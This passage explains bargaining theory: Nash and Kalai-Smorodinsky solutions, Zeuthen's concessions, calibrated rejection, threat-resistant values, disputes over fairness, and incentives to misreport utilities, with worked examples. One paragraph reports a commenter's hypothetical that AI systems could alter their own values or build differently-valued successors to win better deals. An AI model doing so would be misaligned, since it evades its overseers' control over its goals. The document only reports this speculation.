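Both solutions also give less to someone who dislikes risk. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over the tariff that the country may keep on imports from the EU, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both sides are risk-neutral, the two solutions set the tariff at 0.5. If the candidate becomes risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to 0.33 under the Nash solution and 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A responder who uses either solution to calculate the fair split therefore penalises a risk-averse offerer, even under calibrated rejection,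 and gives offerers a reason to misstate their utilities.

### Risk limits and the path to the Nash solution

Zeuthen's risk limit, the highest probability of disagreement that a bargainer would accept to hold out for their own demand, uses the same quantities as the break-even formula. If the demand is worth D, the other side's proposal F and no deal d, the limit is

(D − F) / (D − d).

When F is the offerer's fair share, this is 1 minus the break-even acceptance probability.

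Zeuthen used the risk limits to work out which side would concede. Once each side has made a proposal, the side with the lower limit makes the next concession, because it is less willing to risk losing the deal. Suppose B insists on (5, 10) for the machine and A starts by demanding nine hours.

| A's proposal | Product of payoffs | A's risk limit | B's risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) | 18 | 44% | 80% |
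| (8, 4) | 32 | 38% | 60% |
| (7, 6) | 42 | 29% | 40% |
| (6, 8) | 48 | 17% | 20% |

A has the lower limit in every row and keeps conceding until the two proposals meet at (5, 10). The side that has to concede can also change during bargaining. In the $10 game, if A demands $9 and B demands $8, A's limit is 78% and B's is 88%, so A concedes. If A then asks for $7, B's limit drops to 63% while A's is 71%, so B concedes next.

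The process ends at the Nash solution because comparing the two sides' risk limits is equivalent to comparing the products of the payoffs they propose. Suppose A proposes payoffs (a₁, b₁), B proposes (a₂, b₂), and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A's limit is 1 − a₂/a₁ and B's is 1 − b₁/b₂, so A's limit is lower exactly when a₂b₂ is greater than a₁b₁. The side whose proposal has the smaller product must therefore make a new proposal with a larger one, and this continues until no proposal has a larger product than the one on the table. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits this result to Harsanyi, who translated Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms. Harsanyi (1956) compares the theories in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*.

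The same inequality implies that, under calibrated rejection, the side defending the Nash point needs a lower rejection rate than the side defending any rival proposal. For example, B can deter A's demand for the Kalai-Smorodinsky point by rejecting it a little over 25% of the time, while A has to reject B's demand for the Nash point a little over 33% of the time.

The concession process is a weak account of how people bargain. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objects that it works over several rounds only if the bargainers ignore all earlier concessions. At each step, they compare holding out with giving in completely. But if A has just dropped from nine hours to eight, A would more naturally consider dropping to seven than accepting five, and if B has seen A concede twice, B would expect A to concede again.

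The more recent model in *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) compares proportions in a similar way, but its bargainers don't have to consider total surrender. A proposer looks for a change that is large enough, relative to the proposer's current gain, to be worth making, and small enough, relative to the opponent's gain, for the opponent to accept. At the Nash point of the machine example, A can gain 1% only if B loses 1%. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, B can gain 1% while A loses only half a percent.

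### Holding out at the same risk

People rarely multiply utilities when they argue about what is fair. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, restated the Nash solution as a rule about objections, which bargainers could discuss in ordinary language. A player objects to a proposed agreement when they would rather press for a different one, even at some risk of ending the talks. The proposed agreement is a Nash solution if, for every such objection, the other player would rather insist on the original agreement at the same risk than accept the alternative.

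At the Nash point, (5, 10), A might press for (6.67, 6.67) instead. A gains from this only if the chance of success is above 75%, since 75% of 6.67 is the 5 that A already has. At a 75% chance, B expects 7.5 from insisting on the Nash point and gets 6.67 by conceding, so B would insist and A's objection fails.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky point fails the test. If B presses for (5, 10), the attempt is worthwhile as long as it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. If A insists on the original 6.67 at the same risk, A expects only 4.44, so A would rather concede and get 5.

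The Nash point passes against every alternative, for the same reason that Zeuthen's process ends there. A is willing to run the risk only if the chance of success is greater than A's current payoff divided by the payoff A demands. Because the Nash point has the largest product of payoffs, that ratio is at least as large as B's payoff from conceding divided by B's current payoff. The chance of success is therefore high enough for B to run the risk too. Rubinstein and colleagues note that their definition also works for people whose choices under risk don't follow expected utility theory.

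B's 7.5 is the value of holding out for the Nash point and getting it three times in four, which a responder to a take-it-or-leave-it offer can't do. For that responder, accepting the Kalai-Smorodinsky offer three times in four is worth 5, less than the 6.67 from always accepting it. B can use the test to argue that the Nash point is the stronger claim, but it gives B no reason to reject once A has made the demand.

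### Uncertain demands and competing standards

In 1953 Nash took another approach, using a game in which both players name their demands simultaneously. Each player gets what they demanded if the demands are compatible, and otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs. Nearly any division can be an equilibrium of this game. For example, B's best reply is to demand 10 when A demands 5, and 6.67 when A demands 6.67.

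Nash narrowed this down by making the result of incompatible demands uncertain. In the version Kıbrıs describes, incompatible demands lead to disagreement with some probability, and otherwise the players get what they asked for. As that probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution.

The reason is easier to see if the players are slightly unsure where the frontier lies. On the machine's frontier, twice A's payoff plus B's payoff is 20. Suppose the chance that two demands are compatible falls smoothly as this total rises around 20. Each player should keep asking for more until a 1% larger demand would reduce the chance of success by 1%. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, raising A's demand by 1% adds 0.13 to the total, while raising B's adds only 0.07. A's increase therefore lowers the chance of success twice as much as B's, so A and B can't both be at the point where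 they should stop. If B is, A should ask for less, which leaves B room to ask for more. At (5, 10), a 1% increase by either player adds 0.1, so neither has more reason to back down than the other. The equilibrium gets closer to this point as uncertainty about the frontier shrinks.

Acceptance is uncertain in both calibrated rejection and Nash's game. With calibrated rejection, the responder creates the uncertainty on purpose, while in Nash's game neither player controls it or needs any idea of fairness.

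Bastianello and LiCalzi also interpret the product in terms of uncertain acceptance. They imagine a mediator who can make only one proposal and doesn't know how much either side will insist on. If the two sides' minimum terms are independent, the chance that both accept is the product of their individual chances, so the mediator should choose the proposal that maximizes this product. Suppose the mediator thinks each player's chance of accepting is a tenth of that player's payoff. The Nash point then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1, or 50%, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky point with probability 0.67 × 0.67, or 44%. This ranking depends on independence. If A and B are always stubborn or flexible together, the chance that both accept is the smaller of their individual chances, so the Nash point still succeeds with probability 50%, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky point succeeds with probability 67%.

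Van Damme (1986) let the players bargain over the standard itself. As Kıbrıs describes the game, each player names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions disagree, the players discard every outcome that would give someone more than their own solution awards them, then apply both solutions again to what is left. Suppose B names Nash and A names Kalai-Smorodinsky. A has asked for 6.67, so the players discard every outcome that gives A more, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for the remaining outcomes gives A only 5.71. The next rounds give 5.33 and 5.16, and A's payoff keeps falling towards 5. B's claim stays the same because the Nash solution doesn't change when other options disappear. For a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both players to name Nash. A player who thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is fairer could reply that these rules favour Nash from the start,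 since repeatedly removing other options doesn't change the outcome chosen by a solution that satisfies independence.

### Effort, larger groups and the power to harm

Both solutions depend only on payoffs, so two different negotiations get the same answer if their payoffs match. Kıbrıs notes that critics of the theory have objected to this. Looking only at payoffs can hide how much each side contributed. In *planecrash*, children learning to divide twelve sweets (called jellychips in the story) sometimes have to solve a puzzle together first, which can be harder for one than for the other. Suppose one child would need three sweets to make up for the effort, and the other would need one. Dividing the sweets in proportion to effort, as a child in the story suggests, gives nine and three. Setting aside those four sweets first leaves eight to split equally, so the child who worked harder should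 get seven sweets and the other five.

The 7:5 split is the Shapley value of the puzzle game, once costs are subtracted. The Shapley value gives each member of a group the average amount they add to the total when members join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Neither child can earn anything alone, so whoever joins second adds all eight, and each child joins second in half of the orders.

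A responder who uses this standard still has to get the disagreement point right. If the harder-working child demands nine sweets instead of seven, the break-even acceptance rate is 7/9, or 78%, because the effort is already spent and a rejection would leave that child three sweets worse off than before the puzzle. Comparing only the net gains, four sweets against six, gives 67%, which is too low because it ignores that loss. The timing of the fairness judgement matters for the same reason. Someone who starts counting only after the children have solved the puzzle sees twelve sweets and no remaining costs, and gets an even split of six each.

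With only two people and a common currency, the Shapley value halves the surplus. It becomes more distinctive in larger groups. If a second buyer who values the car at $7,000 joins the used-car sale, the seller could make a surplus of $2,000 with this buyer or $3,000 with the original one, and all three together can still make only $3,000. Averaging the surplus each person adds over the six orders of arrival gives the seller $1,833, the first buyer $833 and the second buyer $333. The second buyer gets a share for improving the seller's position, even though the first buyer gets the car.

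Calculating a Shapley value requires deciding what each group could get on its own, which often depends on what everyone else would do to it. The CoCo value (short for cooperation and competition) bases this on a hypothetical fight in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects that this gives everyone a reason to look for worse ways of hurting other people. Suppose someone acquires an option that makes no difference to them but that another person would pay $1,000 to avoid. In a two-player game, the CoCo value lets them demand $500 for not using it.

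The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also give a larger share to a player who can harm the other, because the threat of harm lowers the other player's payoff at the disagreement point. Suppose A could sabotage B's other work if they fail to agree about the machine, which would leave B at −5. A's share goes up under both solutions, even though A never carries out the sabotage.

| Standard | No deal gives (0, 0) | No deal gives (0, −5) |
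|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5, 10) | (6.25, 7.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.67, 6.67) | (7.14, 5.71) |
| ROSE | (7.5, 5) | (7.5, 5) |

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), aims not to reward this kind of power. In the two-player version with money, one player is randomly given the initiative. That player chooses an action on the assumption that the other will do what is best for themselves, and pays them just enough to choose what is best for both together. The other player then claims any further gain from full coordination, and each player's value is their average over the two orders. A button that only destroys the other player's utility doesn't affect the result, because it reduces the payment that player would need and the total available by the same amount.

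In a bargain without money, the method creates an imaginary currency from the rate at which the two sides' payoffs trade off along the frontier. The machine's frontier is a straight line, so the ROSE point is halfway between A's favourite outcome, (10, 0), and B's, (5, 10). A gets seven and a half hours, more than under either older solution. The disagreement point matters only when it limits how much one side could demand before the other walked away.

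This protection covers threats to do harm regardless of what the other side does. A threat to hurt B only if B refuses A's terms can still raise A's share, but the increase depends on what A stands to gain, not on how badly B would suffer. Some bargains have more than one ROSE point, in which case the two sides must still agree on which to use.

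## When the two sides disagree about what is fair

With so many standards available, two sincere bargainers can easily arrive with different ones. Calibrated rejection lets them reach a deal most of the time, but they still lose some of the surplus on average. Suppose the responder thinks the offerer deserves $5 of the $10, and the offerer sincerely insists on D. If the responder accepts at the break-even rate of 5/D, the two lose an average of (D − 5)/D of the surplus. That is 0.2% if the offerer insists on $5.01, 9% at $5.50, 17% at $6 and 37.5% at $8. For small disagreements, the percentage lost is close to the percentage by which the demand exceeds what the responder considers fair. Udell (2022), in *Abadarian Trades*, calls this loss a "disagreement-about-fairness tax", and points out that people are less likely to incur it if they settle on the same obvious standard.

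Both sides have reason to feel cheated. An offerer who sincerely asks for $6 gets $5 on average, a dollar less than they think they deserve. The responder gets $3.33 on average, less than the $4 that even the offerer would have given them. Several proposals try to reduce this loss without giving anyone a reason to pretend to disagree.

### Accepting deals that are worse for both sides

Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, does this without randomisation. In its four-round prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation gives the players (12, 12) and steady defection gives them (8, 8). Suppose A considers (12, 12) fair, but B thinks it favours A and that the fair result is (11, 13). If A accepted (11, 13), other players could gain by professing B's idea of fairness. A can safely accept (10, 11), however, because B then gets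 less than the 12 that A was willing to give. B can accept it for the same reason, since A gets less than the 11 that B considered fair. Each thinks the other has paid for being unreasonable, and both do better than they would by defecting throughout. (The figures are only illustrative. In this game, B can get at most about 12.7 when A gets 11.)

The general rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also ends up below its fair payoff. Yudkowsky adds a similar rule for when bargaining fails, which rules out giving in to blackmail. A player should accept less than its Nash equilibrium payoff, here 8, only if the other player also gets less than 8.

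The rule requires deals that waste some of the available payoff. In the repeated game, the players can create one by both defecting in one of the four rounds, which gives them (11, 11). The responder in a $10 ultimatum game can only accept or reject, so an intermediate outcome requires randomising, which a commenter on the 2013 post suggested. If A accepts (11, 13) 80% of the time and defects otherwise, B expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from agreeing with A. A expects 10.4. The 80% is the break-even acceptance probability when each player gets 8 without a deal.

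Yudkowsky also describes how two players could find a compromise. Each makes a list of acceptable deals that starts with the one they consider fair. Every later deal is more unfair to the list's owner and worse for the other player. A's list might begin (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), and B's might begin (96, 104), (95, 102), (94, 100). If both lists continue in the same way, they meet at (92, 96), the fifth deal on each. The players then get 188 between them instead of 200, a loss of 6%.

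Starting from a greedier position would have hurt A. If A's list had begun at (104, 96) and fallen at the same rate, the lists would have met at (88, 88). But a list that starts too generously rewards people who exaggerate. Yudkowsky suggests ending the list well before it reaches the no-deal payoffs, so that someone with a very skewed idea of fairness gets no deal.

### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

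In the discussion of the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule, under which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Suppose the offerer thinks a fair split is $6 for itself and $4 for the responder, while the responder thinks it is $5 each. The offerer gets $5, the responder gets $4, and neither gets the remaining dollar. The following table compares this rule with calibrated rejection, giving the offerer's payoff first.

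| Offerer's demand | Calibrated rejection | Surplus lost | Armstrong's rule | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.01 | $5.00 and $4.98 | 0.2% | $5.00 and $4.99 | 0.1% |
| $5.50 | $5.00 and $4.09 | 9% | $5.00 and $4.50 | 5% |
| $6.00 | $5.00 and $3.33 | 17% | $5.00 and $4.00 | 10% |
| $8.00 | $5.00 and $1.25 | 37.5% | $5.00 and $2.00 | 30% |

The offerer gets the same either way, and the responder does better under Armstrong's rule. Armstrong argued that no rule can do better if neither side may get more than the other considers fair. In the example with the two lists, Armstrong's rule gives (96, 100), which is better for both players than (92, 96).

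Two people who both use calibrated rejection can come close to this result if they can agree on a lottery. Tom Shlomi, a commenter on *Abadarian Trades*, suggests choosing at random between one side's fair split, the other's, and no deal. For the $6 demand, the right odds are a 40% chance of an even split, a 50% chance of $6 for the offerer and $4 for the responder, and a 10% chance of nothing. The offerer then gets $5 on average and the responder $4. Shlomi would give each side slightly less than this, so that neither gains by claiming a different standard. If the offerer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of $4, the two can't arrange a lottery, and the responder has to use random rejection instead.

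The main objection to Armstrong's rule is that it gives nobody a reason to be generous. The offerer's opinion about fairness affects only the responder's payoff. An offerer who says the responder deserves $1 gets the same $5 as one who says $4. A commenter on the 2013 post imagined "pirates", who care first about their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other player. A pirate would leave the responder with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, even a tiny penalty for unfair claims would deter pirates, because such claims would lower their own payoff.

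In reply, another commenter described Armstrong's rule as Yudkowsky's with the penalty set to zero. Larger penalties put more pressure on others to accept one's standard, but they waste more when the disagreement is honest. The commenter thought a penalty of zero was best if the players could read each other's decision procedures and had reliably committed to ignoring blackmail. The critic who raised the problem of pirates partly agreed, expecting penalties to shrink towards zero as players became better at reading each other. In the example with the two lists, each step lowers the other player's payoff by half as much as it lowers the list owner's. If the fraction were a tenth instead of a half, the lists would meet at about (95.6, 99.6), close to Armstrong's (96, 100).

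Yudkowsky defended the penalty on the grounds that some people will accept a bad deal. Suppose an offerer claims to deserve $9. Under Armstrong's rule, a firm responder gives them $5, the same as if they had asked for an even split, and a responder who agrees to anything gives them $9. The offerer loses no money by making the claim, and gains on average if even one responder in a thousand agrees to anything. Once everyone makes such claims, two people who each think the other deserves $1 get $1 each and waste $8. If a penalty cut the greedy offerer's payoff from firm responders to $4.50, claiming $9 would pay only if more than one responder in nine would agree to anything.

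### Fair sets that must overlap

Garrabrant (2017) turned Yudkowsky's principle into a general procedure in *Cooperative Oracles*, a series of posts written with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which that player doesn't feel exploited. It may include outcomes in which the player exploits someone else. The procedure takes the outcomes in everyone's fair set and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them.

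This works only if the fair sets have at least one outcome in common. *Cooperative Oracles* ensures that they do by restricting what a player may call fair. Whatever mixed strategies the others use, the player must have at least one acceptable response, meaning one that leaves the player unexploited. Any mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable, and the set of acceptable responses must satisfy a continuity condition as the others' strategies change. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is an acceptable response to the others', and this combination belongs to every fair set.

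The examples use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, their payoffs, as a later post in *Cooperative Oracles* writes them, are

U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q.

Full cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A player can't always insist on getting at least 1, because no response achieves that against someone who always defects. But a player can refuse to let the other get a higher payoff. If the player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, this standard requires p to be at most q. If both players have this standard, p must equal q, and the best such outcome is full cooperation.

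In the second example, each player thinks they should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore considers 1.1 fair for themselves and 0.8 fair for the other. To discourage the other from holding out for a different split, each also lowers the other's limit by 0.1 for every unit by which their own payoff falls short of 1.1. An outcome is fair to both if

U₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − U₁) and U₁ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − U₂).

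Each condition limits one player's payoff to 0.69 plus a tenth of the other's. At the best point that satisfies both, the players get the same payoff u, so u = 0.69 + 0.1u. This gives u = 23/30, or about 0.77, which they get if each cooperates 77% of the time. Armstrong's rule, with no penalty, would give them 0.8 each. Of the 0.23 that each loses compared with full cooperation, 0.2 comes from the disagreement and 0.03 from the penalties.

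Fair sets protect only players with demanding standards. In the third example, one player won't accept less than the other gets, and the other considers any outcome fair as long as they themselves always cooperate. Every choice the demanding player could make is then both mutually fair and Pareto optimal, so the procedure doesn't determine the other player's payoff, which could be anything from 1 to −1.

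Bystanders cause a different problem. *Cooperative Oracles* adds a third player to the first example, who can't act and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. Any outcome that is better for one player is then worse for another, so even mutual defection is Pareto optimal. The post proposes a refined version of Pareto optimality to fix this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining strategies that benefit everyone without requiring them to agree on what is fair.

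### Which lies calibrated rejection deters

An offerer gains nothing under calibrated rejection by pretending to think a demand is fair, because the acceptance rate depends on the demand and not on the offerer's sincerity. But to calculate that rate, the responder needs to know what a deal is worth to the offerer, what the offerer would get without one, and how the offerer feels about risk. Lies about these can change the fair share or the break-even rate.

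In the used-car sale, the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Suppose the buyer thinks an even split of the gains is fair and believes whatever the seller says about their situation.

| Seller's claim | Asking price | Buyer accepts | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | $6,500 | always | $1,500 |
| $7,000 is the fair price | $7,000 | just under 75% | just under $1,500 |
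| The car is worth $6,000 to me | $7,000 | always | $2,000 |
| I dislike risk (square-root utility) | $7,000 | just under 87% | about $1,730 |

Exaggerating the car's value is the most profitable of these lies, because $7,000 then looks like an even split and the buyer never rejects it. Claiming to have another buyer willing to pay $6,000 would work just as well. If the seller claims to dislike risk, the fair price stays at $6,500, but rejection seems like a bigger punishment than it is, so the buyer rejects too rarely.

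In the discussion of *Abadarian Trades*, Shlomi argued that calibrated rejection isn't especially vulnerable to lies about utility, since every method that always reaches the Pareto frontier has the same weakness. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, compared this to a utopian legal system that works perfectly except that people in power have an incentive to abuse it. Shlomi agreed, but replied that such a system would still be worth having, and that treating money as utility is usually reasonable when everything at stake has a monetary value. Kokotajlo was mainly interested in AI systems that could read each other's minds, which would expose ordinary lies. Shlomi answered that a system might still change its own values, or build a successor with different ones, to get a better deal. But if the systems could also see each other's histories, Shlomi expected existing bargaining theory to be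 enough for them to bargain well.

### Pretending to like risk more, or less

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give less to someone who dislikes risk, so people have a reason to hide that dislike. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, worked out what happens when both sides do this under the Nash solution. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, describes the simplest case. Two people divide a single good, and everyone knows that both want as much of it as possible. The utility functions they report determine the Nash solution, and they may claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral but not risk-seeking. Each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other claims, so they split the good evenly.

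For example, in the tariff negotiation Kıbrıs describes, the candidate country wants a high tariff and the European Union wants a low one. The table shows the tariff for each pair of claims, where "risk-averse" means square-root utility.

| Candidate's claim | EU's claim | Nash tariff | Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Risk-neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk-neutral | Risk-averse | 0.67 | 0.62 |
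| Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Risk-averse | Risk-averse | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under either solution, a risk-averse candidate facing a risk-neutral EU can raise the tariff to 0.5 by lying. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution reduces the gain from lying but doesn't remove the incentive.

Crawford and Varian's conclusion for a single good carries over fully to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Each side reports a utility function, v₁ or v₂, that runs from 0 for getting nothing to 1 for getting everything. The solution gives one side the share x for which v₁(x) = v₂(1 − x). A risk-neutral report is a straight line, and every risk-averse report lies above it. Someone who claims to be risk-averse therefore appears to need a smaller share to reach any given level of satisfaction, and so gets a smaller share. Reporting a straight line is best whatever the other side reports, and if both sides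 do so, each gets half.

In this case the lies do little damage. They remove the penalty for disliking risk and lead to the even split that most people would have chosen for the $10 anyway. Gómez shows that the outcome is less predictable if people may also claim to enjoy risk, because many divisions can then be equilibria. If the claims are too extreme for the Nash solution to apply, Gómez assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything, so each side must get at least the utility it would expect from the toss. In one example, the more risk-averse person would get a third of the goods if both were honest, half if neither could claim to enjoy risk, and anything from a quarter to a half without that restriction. Whoever commits to a claim first can choose the division within this range.

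With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they want, and no single lie is best against every opponent. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied a class of solutions that includes both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. For every solution in this class, the equilibria of the lying game include the allocations that would result if both people had equal budgets and bought what they really wanted at market prices. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends the analysis to people who already own goods, and to every solution that is Pareto optimal and leaves nobody worse off than without a deal. The choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions may therefore matter less when people lie than when they are honest.

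Calibrated rejection adds a reason to lie in the opposite direction. Suppose a risk-neutral offerer in the $10 game claims to have square-root utility, and the responder believes it and uses the Nash solution. The offerer's fair share falls to $3.33, but the responder also thinks that rejection hurts the offerer more than it does. The responder therefore accepts a demand of $9 with probability just under √(3.33/9), or about 61%. The offerer expects about $5.48, more than the $5 it would get by being honest. Responders can avoid this by taking an even split of the money as fair and treating every offerer as risk-neutral, though they will then reject some offers unnecessarily.

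### Why every solution on the frontier rewards some lie

Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* gives a proof that covers every bargaining solution that always picks a point on the Pareto frontier and treats the two sides equally when their situations are symmetric. The proof compares two bargains between A and B, each with five options. The players can also agree on lotteries over those options. A's payoff comes first.

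| Option | True payoffs, bargain 1 | Payoffs after a lie in either bargain | True payoffs, bargain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Q | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| R | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| S | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| T | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

If everyone is honest, both bargains are symmetric, so the solution must pick Q in bargain 1, which gives each player 0.95, and T in bargain 2, which gives each 0.55. Suppose B lies in bargain 1 and claims that Q is worth only 0.4 to B. In bargain 2, A lies instead and exaggerates the value of Q and S. Both lies lead to the payoffs in the middle column, so the solution must give the same result in both bargains.

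The frontier of the middle column runs from P to Q and then to R. If the solution picks a lottery between P and Q, B gains by lying, because any such lottery really gives B more than 0.95. If it picks Q, R or a lottery between them, A gains by lying, because A really gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. So one of the two must gain by lying.

B's lie raises B's true payoff from 0.95 to about 0.96 under the Nash solution and to about 0.97 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These gains are small, but Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, shows that a liar who knows the other side's preferences can gain much more. The liar can get any outcome that the other side prefers to no deal by claiming to prefer no deal to every other outcome. In the car sale, a seller could claim that the car is worth $7,900 to them. An even split of the apparent surplus sets the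 price at $7,950, so the buyer gains $50 and believes that the seller gained the same amount. If the buyer also lies and claims that the car is worth only $5,100 to them, there seems to be nothing to gain from a sale, and no deal takes place.

If the buyer believes the $7,900 figure, the price looks fair and calibrated rejection offers no protection. If the buyer ignores the claim and still treats $6,500 as fair, the seller is demanding a gain of $2,950 instead of $1,500. The buyer then accepts less than 51% of the time, so the seller gains less on average than by asking for $6,500.

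Bargainers can remove the incentive to lie if they give up the frontier. In Armstrong's example, they flip a coin and the winner decides everything. The winner has no reason to lie, and nothing the loser says makes any difference. This loses no value on average when two risk-neutral people divide $10, but it can lose a lot in other bargains. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* notes that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both better for the two sides, before the coin toss, than this kind of random dictatorship. In the machine example, if the winner takes their maximum and the loser gets nothing, the average payoffs are (5, 5). The Nash solution gives (5, 10) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives (6.67, 6.67).

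In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong lists more practical defences. People can investigate what the other side really values, for example from its past behaviour, and refuse to deal with anyone who makes this difficult. They can hide their preferences, so that a liar doesn't know how far to go. They can deal with many partners, since a lie that exploits one may not work on another. Armstrong doesn't consider any of these a principled solution.

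### Deals that hidden values make impossible

If neither side knows the other's values, an exaggerated claim can block a deal that both would have wanted. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can completely prevent this. In their model, a risk-neutral seller and a risk-neutral buyer bargain over one object. Each knows only their own value for it, and the two values are independent. Each value can fall anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap. Either person can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and nobody else contributes money. Under these conditions, no procedure leads to a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

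The proof uses the revelation principle to cover all possible procedures. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both people for their values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If either person could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by changing strategy in the original game, so the original strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium. The proof therefore only needs to show that no mediated procedure in which neither person gains by lying produces every worthwhile sale.

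The buyer and seller must both be rewarded for being honest about what the item is worth to them, and the surplus from trade is too small to cover both rewards. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to each of them. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average surplus would be $1,667, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero. But to have no reason to lie, the buyer and seller would each need to gain $1,667 on average. An outsider would have to add the missing $1,667 per pair, on average.

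Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example leads to a sale only when the car is worth at least $2,500 more to the buyer than to the seller. In a simple game that achieves this, both people write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the seller writes two thirds of the car's value to them plus $2,500, and the buyer writes two thirds of its value to them plus $833. With Yudkowsky's figures, the seller writes $5,833, the buyer writes $6,167, and they trade at $6,000. If the car were worth only $7,000 to the buyer, the buyer would write $5,500 and they would lose a surplus of $2,000. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail in this way, but these are the sales with the smallest surplus, so only about 16% of the total surplus is lost.

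The theorem doesn't apply to every deal. If everyone knows that the car is never worth more than $6,000 to the seller or less than $7,000 to the buyer, a fixed price of $6,500 always leads to a sale. A fixed price can also work when the ranges overlap, if only certain values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. The $10 game isn't affected either, because both players know how much there is to divide. In most real deals, though, at least one side is uncertain about what the other stands to gain. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) still treats the result as evidence that private information is a fundamental obstacle to efficient deals.

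Calibrated rejection can't avoid this obstacle, because it is itself a bargaining procedure. Suppose a seller asks for $7,000 and says that the car is worth $6,000 to them. Some sellers who say this are telling the truth, and $7,000 splits the gains evenly. Others value the car at only $5,000, so the fair price is $6,500. A buyer who can't tell them apart has to accept less than 75% of the time to deter the liars. The buyer then loses more than a quarter of the deals with honest sellers, each of which would have produced a surplus of $2,000.

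## Repeated offers, other partners and threats

A buyer who turns down $7,000 for a car will often hear a lower price a minute later, and the seller may have another buyer coming in the afternoon. The break-even formula ruled both out by assuming that a rejected offerer gets the disagreement payoff d and nothing more. If the offerer can expect something better, that expectation takes the place of d. It is called the continuation value, V, and an unfair demand doesn't pay as long as

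p < (F − V) / (D − V).

In the $10 game, with a fair share of $5, the limits on the responder's acceptance rate are:

| Offerer expects after a rejection | Limit for a demand of $6 | Limit for a demand of $9 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 83% | 56% |
| $2.50 | 71% | 38% |
| $4.00 | 50% | 20% |
| $4.50 | 33% | 11% |
| $5.00 | 0% | 0% |

### When the offerer can ask again

A responder who ignores V and judges each offer separately does badly. Suppose the offerer demands $9, then $8, $7, $6 and finally $5, stopping as soon as the responder accepts. The $5 demand is certain to be accepted. The $6 demand is accepted with probability 5/6, so the offerer expects 5/6 × $6 + 1/6 × $5 = $5.83 at that point. Working back in the same way, the offerer expects $6.67 when demanding $7, $7.50 when demanding $8 and $8.33 when demanding $9 at the start. The responder expects the other $1.67, only 67 cents more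 than they would get by accepting everything. If the offerer comes down in smaller steps, the responder gets even less.

A commenter on Samin's 2024 post raised this problem and considered having the responder refuse all further unfair offers after rejecting the first. The reply was that an offerer could still open by demanding $9, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offer an even split if the responder refuses. That earns the offerer 0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $5 = $7 and leaves the responder $3. Accepting less often doesn't solve the problem, because V is $5 here. Even if the responder takes the $1 offer only one time in a hundred, the offerer expects $5.04.

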